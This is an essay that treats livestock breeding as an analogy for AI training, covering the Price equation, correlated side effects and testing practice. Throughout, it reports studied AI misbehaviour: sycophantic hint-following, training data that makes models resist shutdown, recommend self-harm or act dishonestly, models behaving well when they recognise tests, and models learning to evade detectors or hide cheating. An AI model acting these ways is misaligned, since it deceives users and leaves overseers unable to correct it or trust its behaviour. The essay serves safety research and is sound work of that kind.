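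The essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the comparison between breeding and AI training. It replies to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare training with natural selection and expect training to produce AI with goals its makers did not want. The essay argues that breeding is the better comparison because breeders and developers both choose the environment and what to reward. Many dog breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, which suggests that deliberate selection can produce the dispositions people want.

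However, dogs are poor evidence about unmeasured traits, because people who live with a dog notice when it bites and can avoid breeding from it. Dog breeders also produced flat-faced breeds that struggle to breathe, although nobody wanted the breathing problems.

### Weak links in the livestock evidence

Selection can clearly change traits outside the breeding goal. Van Marle-Köster and Visser describe how fertility, welfare and health suffered while breeders concentrated on growth, and the formula for correlated response explains how this can happen.

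The evidence about dispositions is thinner. The two best cases, turkeys selected for weight and hens selected for egg number, each come from a single line. The link between leanness and tail biting comes from one breed on one farm, the main results on eggs and feather pecking contradict each other, and little evidence suggests that modern sows are worse mothers. Some of the reported links are favorable. Feed-efficient pigs were less active and perhaps calmer, and sows with genes for large litters tended to savage their piglets less.

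These weaknesses do limited damage to the argument, which requires only that some dispositions changed, in either direction. A pig that became calmer without anyone intending it is as good an example as a turkey that became more fearful. But the mixed results count against the stronger claim that selection for output generally makes dispositions worse.

The published cases also cannot show how often dispositions change, because they are not a random sample. Researchers mostly studied behaviors that farmers had complained about.

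The reasons breeders did not record behavior apply to AI to varying degrees. The cost of measurement matters less, because a computer can score thousands of answers in the time an observer takes to watch one pen of pigs. Incentives may matter more, because users of GPT-4o liked the version that flattered them, whereas pork buyers were indifferent to a pig's temperament. Problems can also be masked in AI, since safety training can improve a model's behavior in chats while it still misbehaves as an agent.

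Problems also take longer to recognize in livestock breeding than in AI development. Groen Kennisnet's *Negative effects of animal breeding* (2024), a page from a Dutch agricultural knowledge site, explains that people usually notice unfavorable correlated responses only afterwards, because it takes a while to realize they are not a coincidence. An AI developer who suspects a change can test for it within days.

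### Gradient training does not choose among animals

A breeder starts with a varied herd and breeds from some of the animals. In gradient training, a program calculates how each weight of a single model should change to improve the model's score, then changes all the weights slightly. No models are selected from a varied population, so it is not obvious that results about selection apply.

Soubki and colleagues' answer is to treat the model's possible answers as the population. Training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, much as selection gives some animals more offspring than others. Let s be the amount of a trait in one answer, such as 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other. Let T be the average of s over everything the model might answer, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. Then

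change in T = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. The last term is zero for traits that observers can score from the answer alone, such as flattery, because an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. If a model flatters in 30 percent of its answers and a training step makes each flattering answer 10 percent more likely, flattery rises to 33 percent and the covariance is 0.03.

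The formula for correlated response is a special case. Here ω is an animal's number of offspring relative to the average, and s is its breeding value for trait 2, which nobody recorded. If the traits are normally distributed, an animal one standard deviation above average in trait 1 has an expected breeding value for trait 2 of h1 × h2 × rg × σp2 above average. The chosen parents are on average i standard deviations above the mean in trait 1, so the covariance is i × h1 × h2 × rg × σp2.

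The Price equation answers the objection only because it holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it. *Direct From Darwin* (2026), a paper that derives training algorithms from evolutionary theory, calls the equation "foundational, albeit tautological." Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the changes they measured in real models, with a correlation of 0.98 in one experiment. This shows that they sampled enough answers to estimate the equation's terms well, but it is not independent evidence that training works like breeding.

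Their experiment on sycophancy is more informative. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also included another person's suggested answer. They varied how often this hint was right, then tested whether the model would follow wrong hints.

The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of three runs where hints were right 50 percent of the time, two of three at 75 percent, and two of three at 90 percent. When hints were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. The questions had four options, so a random guess is right 25 percent of the time, and following the hint beat guessing only in the conditions where the habit sometimes developed.

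This is close to a correlated response, because the reward never depended on agreeing with anyone. Following a usually correct hint may be a good way to earn the reward, but the resulting disposition is still one that nobody chose. Similarly, if a hen lays more eggs by keeping her cage mates from the feed, a breeder who selects for egg production also gets that disposition without choosing it.

One further reply to the objection is that some models of evolution are themselves gradient methods. *Direct From Darwin* describes Russell Lande's standard equation for evolutionary change as "literally gradient ascent," and mentions earlier work in which one kind of evolutionary algorithm becomes equivalent to ordinary gradient training in a mathematical limit. Another reply is that developers also choose among variants when they decide which version to release and build on. *Natural Selection Favors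 AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that this kind of selection will spread whatever traits help an AI system to be adopted, and notes that current training could encourage sycophancy.

The objection still applies to speed, because rates of change in livestock are no guide to how quickly training can change a model's disposition or reverse the change. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that what animals learn during their lives dies with them, so each generation changes the balance of inherited traits only slightly. A model keeps what it learns at every training step. One training run might therefore change a disposition much more than ten generations of breeding would, and a little more training might reverse the change.

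### Developers train dispositions directly

Pig breeders mostly left behavior out of the breeding goal, whereas AI developers reward honesty and harmlessness and penalize their opposites. According to the essay on selective breeding, developers can also adjust every weight toward the behavior they want instead of waiting for a useful mutation, and a language model, unlike a dog's genome, can represent a concept such as human welfare. The essay acknowledges that a model may understand what its developers want without acting on it.

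These are real advantages, and the success of training Claude on ethical advice suggests that developers can use them. But selecting on one disposition can change another. Rauw and colleagues cite evidence that rats selected for low emotional reactivity (moving around a lot and defecating little in a brightly lit runway) were more aggressive than rats selected for high reactivity. Mice selected for building large nests were also more aggressive than those selected for small ones. A breeder who measured only reactivity or nest size would have judged both programs successful and missed the difference in aggression.

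Language models trained to be warm became less accurate, much as pigs and poultry selected for production developed behavioral side effects. Direct training protects the dispositions that developers have named and can score properly. This leaves fewer dispositions unmeasured, but each new target is another source of side effects.

### Models are cheap to copy and test

Unlike a breeder with a sow, a developer can make exact copies of a model and place them in different settings within minutes, then ask each copy thousands of questions. If a change is so easy to find, the argument goes, developers have no excuse for missing it and need not repeat the livestock experience.

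Tests that are easy to run help only if somebody thinks of the right one. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to produce 6,575 small training datasets. Many of these read like ordinary training data but made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. Ye and colleagues then showed some of the datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviors each dataset would cause.

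| Who predicted the side effect | Named any behavior the dataset caused | Named the behavior it was built to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| A leading language model | 86% | 57% |

The middle column overstates how well everyone did. About 67 percent of the datasets in this test made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so anyone who always answered "more likely" would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. Much of the language model's advantage in that column also came from giving that answer. The last column is a fairer measure, and there the researchers did only a little better than chance, even though they had a list of eight options, which a developer checking a real dataset would not have.

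Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that would surprise people, so their collection cannot show how common such data is. They do mention a case from a commercial product: data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills turned out, after release, to have made it more dishonest.

The objection therefore holds for testing but not for foresight. It also applies less well to repeating the training. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, but repeating the full training of a leading model would be very expensive, so developers usually have only one run to study.

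### No stable genetic correlation to estimate

Breeders can estimate the genetic correlation between growth and fearfulness and use it to predict the next generation, but there is no standard figure for the correlation between coding skill and honesty in language models. Any such link depends on the model, the training data and the prompts, and developers can change it. *Engineering the generalisation landscape of LLMs* describes a method of linking two traits artificially. The method linked a love of owls to the misaligned character that emerges from harmful training data, so that training on several such datasets also produced a model that loved owls. It also weakened the link between narrow harmful data and general misbehavior.

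Genetic correlations are not stable either. Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*, cite a commercial pig population in which the heritability of a growth trait halved within a few years of the start of genomic selection. The trait's genetic correlation with a fitness trait became 50 percent more negative; a correlation of -0.2, for example, would become -0.3. *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity* reports that such changes were slow before genomic selection, and that researchers have since found rapid changes in broilers too. It also reports that the correlations appear to shift less when the analysis includes the animals' DNA data.

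Even the sign of a genetic correlation can be unexpected. *Untangling the positive genetic correlation between rainbow trout growth and survival* lists several reasons why two traits may be positively correlated when theory predicts a trade-off, and notes that the relationship may reverse in a different environment.

Breeders cope by repeatedly re-estimating the correlations. The method Gowane and colleagues tested uses three generations at a time, two to make predictions and the third to check them. AI developers could do something similar over much shorter periods. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a model while training it on arithmetic word problems. Features associated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker. But this lasted only three to five of the 20 training steps, after which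 the features leveled off while the model's arithmetic kept improving.

A correlation measured before training can therefore indicate the direction of change for a short time, but it does not predict the result of a long training run. The researchers describe the Price equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast future ones. Breeders' correlations are more reliable, and usually hold well enough to plan a few generations ahead.

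The estimation would be easier for some kinds of AI training. In evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, the engineer's choices determine the counterpart of genetic variance, according to *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026). But developers train most language models with gradients and have no equivalent measure of variance.

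### What follows for AI, and what does not

The conclusion that training changes a model's unmeasured dispositions is almost certainly true if very small changes count. A model has so many dispositions that training is very unlikely to leave every unmeasured one exactly as it was. But this follows from the Price equation without any evidence from livestock, and it would also be true of almost any other process that changes a model. Developers need to know whether the changes are large enough to matter, and the livestock record cannot show that.

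The livestock record cannot be used to predict the direction of side effects in AI, because even within farm animals the direction depends on the species, the selected trait and perhaps the test. The size of the side effects is no more predictable. For tail biting in one pig breed, the plausible correlations implied anything from no effect to a serious problem within ten generations.

The danger posed by a behavioral side effect also depends on what the animal or model can do. A fearful turkey mostly harms itself and its owner's profits. A slightly more deceptive model might do no harm as a writing assistant but a great deal of harm if it manages a company's computers. Estimating that risk requires studies of models and how people use them.

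The livestock comparison is more useful for showing how competent people can miss a change. Breeders had good records, strong motives and skilled statisticians, but they still learned little about behavior because their records covered other traits. AI developers can avoid some of the same mistakes.

### Practical parallels and where they fail

An earlier checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model from before a stage of training, can serve as a control line. In some ways it is better than a livestock control line, because it is the exact ancestor of the trained model and does not drift. The closest equivalent in livestock is the frozen semen that let French researchers compare pigs of 1977 and 1998, though this method showed only half of the genetic difference.

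But a developer who compares a model with an earlier checkpoint still has the equivalent of only one selected line. In the sycophancy experiment, runs with equally reliable hints ended very differently, and Ye and colleagues found that some of their side effects did not recur when they trained on the same data again. A difference between one old and one new model shows that this model changed, but the developer has to repeat the training, at least on a smaller model, to find out whether the method reliably causes the change. Saving checkpoints during training also helps show when a trait changed, and Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training instead of only at the end.

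For AI, the counterpart of a broad breeding goal would be a broad record of behavior before and after training. *Genetic Variance Estimation over Time in Broiler Breeding Programmes* reports that commercial poultry programs now typically include 40 to 50 traits. A developer could easily score that many dispositions. But with 50 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, two or three would show a change by chance, so the developer should repeat any positive result with new prompts.

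Nobody has a complete list of what a language model might do. People have watched chickens for thousands of years, so a hen is unlikely to behave in a way nobody has seen, but a model can take on a character that no tester has imagined. Breeders who recorded only egg counts cannot go back and measure how often those hens pecked. Developers should therefore store a model's answers as well as its scores, so that they can check old data for traits they had not thought to measure.

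Tests should also resemble the conditions of use. *The unpaved road towards efficient selective breeding in insects for food* (2024) cites an experiment in which selecting vinegar flies for body mass changed their development time only when they were selected under poor nutrition. Sows from a line selected for piglet survival savaged piglets indoors but not outdoors. Developers should therefore test a model on long tasks with software tools as well as in short chats.

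The parallel fails because some AI models seem to recognize tests and may behave well for that reason. A sow may react to a strange pen, but she does not know it is a test. Making a model's test more realistic is valuable partly because it makes the test harder to recognize.

AI agents need to be tested in groups for the same reason hens do. Copies of one AI model are as closely related as possible (r = 1), so the expression for the response to selection under competition between group mates reduces to a variance, σT², which cannot be negative. If each candidate model works in a group of its own copies, choosing the one whose copies score best should therefore not favor a model that harms its group.

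That advantage disappears when agents deal with people or with other companies' models. An agent that cooperates with its copies and exploits everyone else would do very well in a test that included only its copies. Developers also need to test agents in mixed groups and score the whole group's results. Even then, the simple model may not apply, since it assumes each group mate adds a fixed amount of help or harm. Agents can also coordinate, which hens do not do in any comparable way.

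Finally, developers should be careful with fixes that remove only the visible symptom. Beak trimming reduced deaths from pecking without removing the urge to peck. *Mutilating Procedures, Management Practices, and Housing Conditions That May Affect the Welfare* quotes Nicol and co-workers' view that selection and management based on an understanding of feather pecking "compare favorably" with trimming beaks and dimming the lights. For a model, the equivalent of trimming would be a filter that blocks bad answers, or a penalty that teaches the model not to mention its cheating.

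Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward. This might work if the score for the trait is accurate. If the score comes from a detector that the model can evade, training will also favor answers that evade it, and the trait will become harder to measure.

A filter has a clear advantage over beak trimming because installing it injures nobody. It may also be enough if the developer's only concern is what users see. The remaining risk is that the filter hides a growing problem. A developer can easily prevent this by running the same behavioral tests with the filter turned off, just as a breeder can leave the beaks of a test flock intact.
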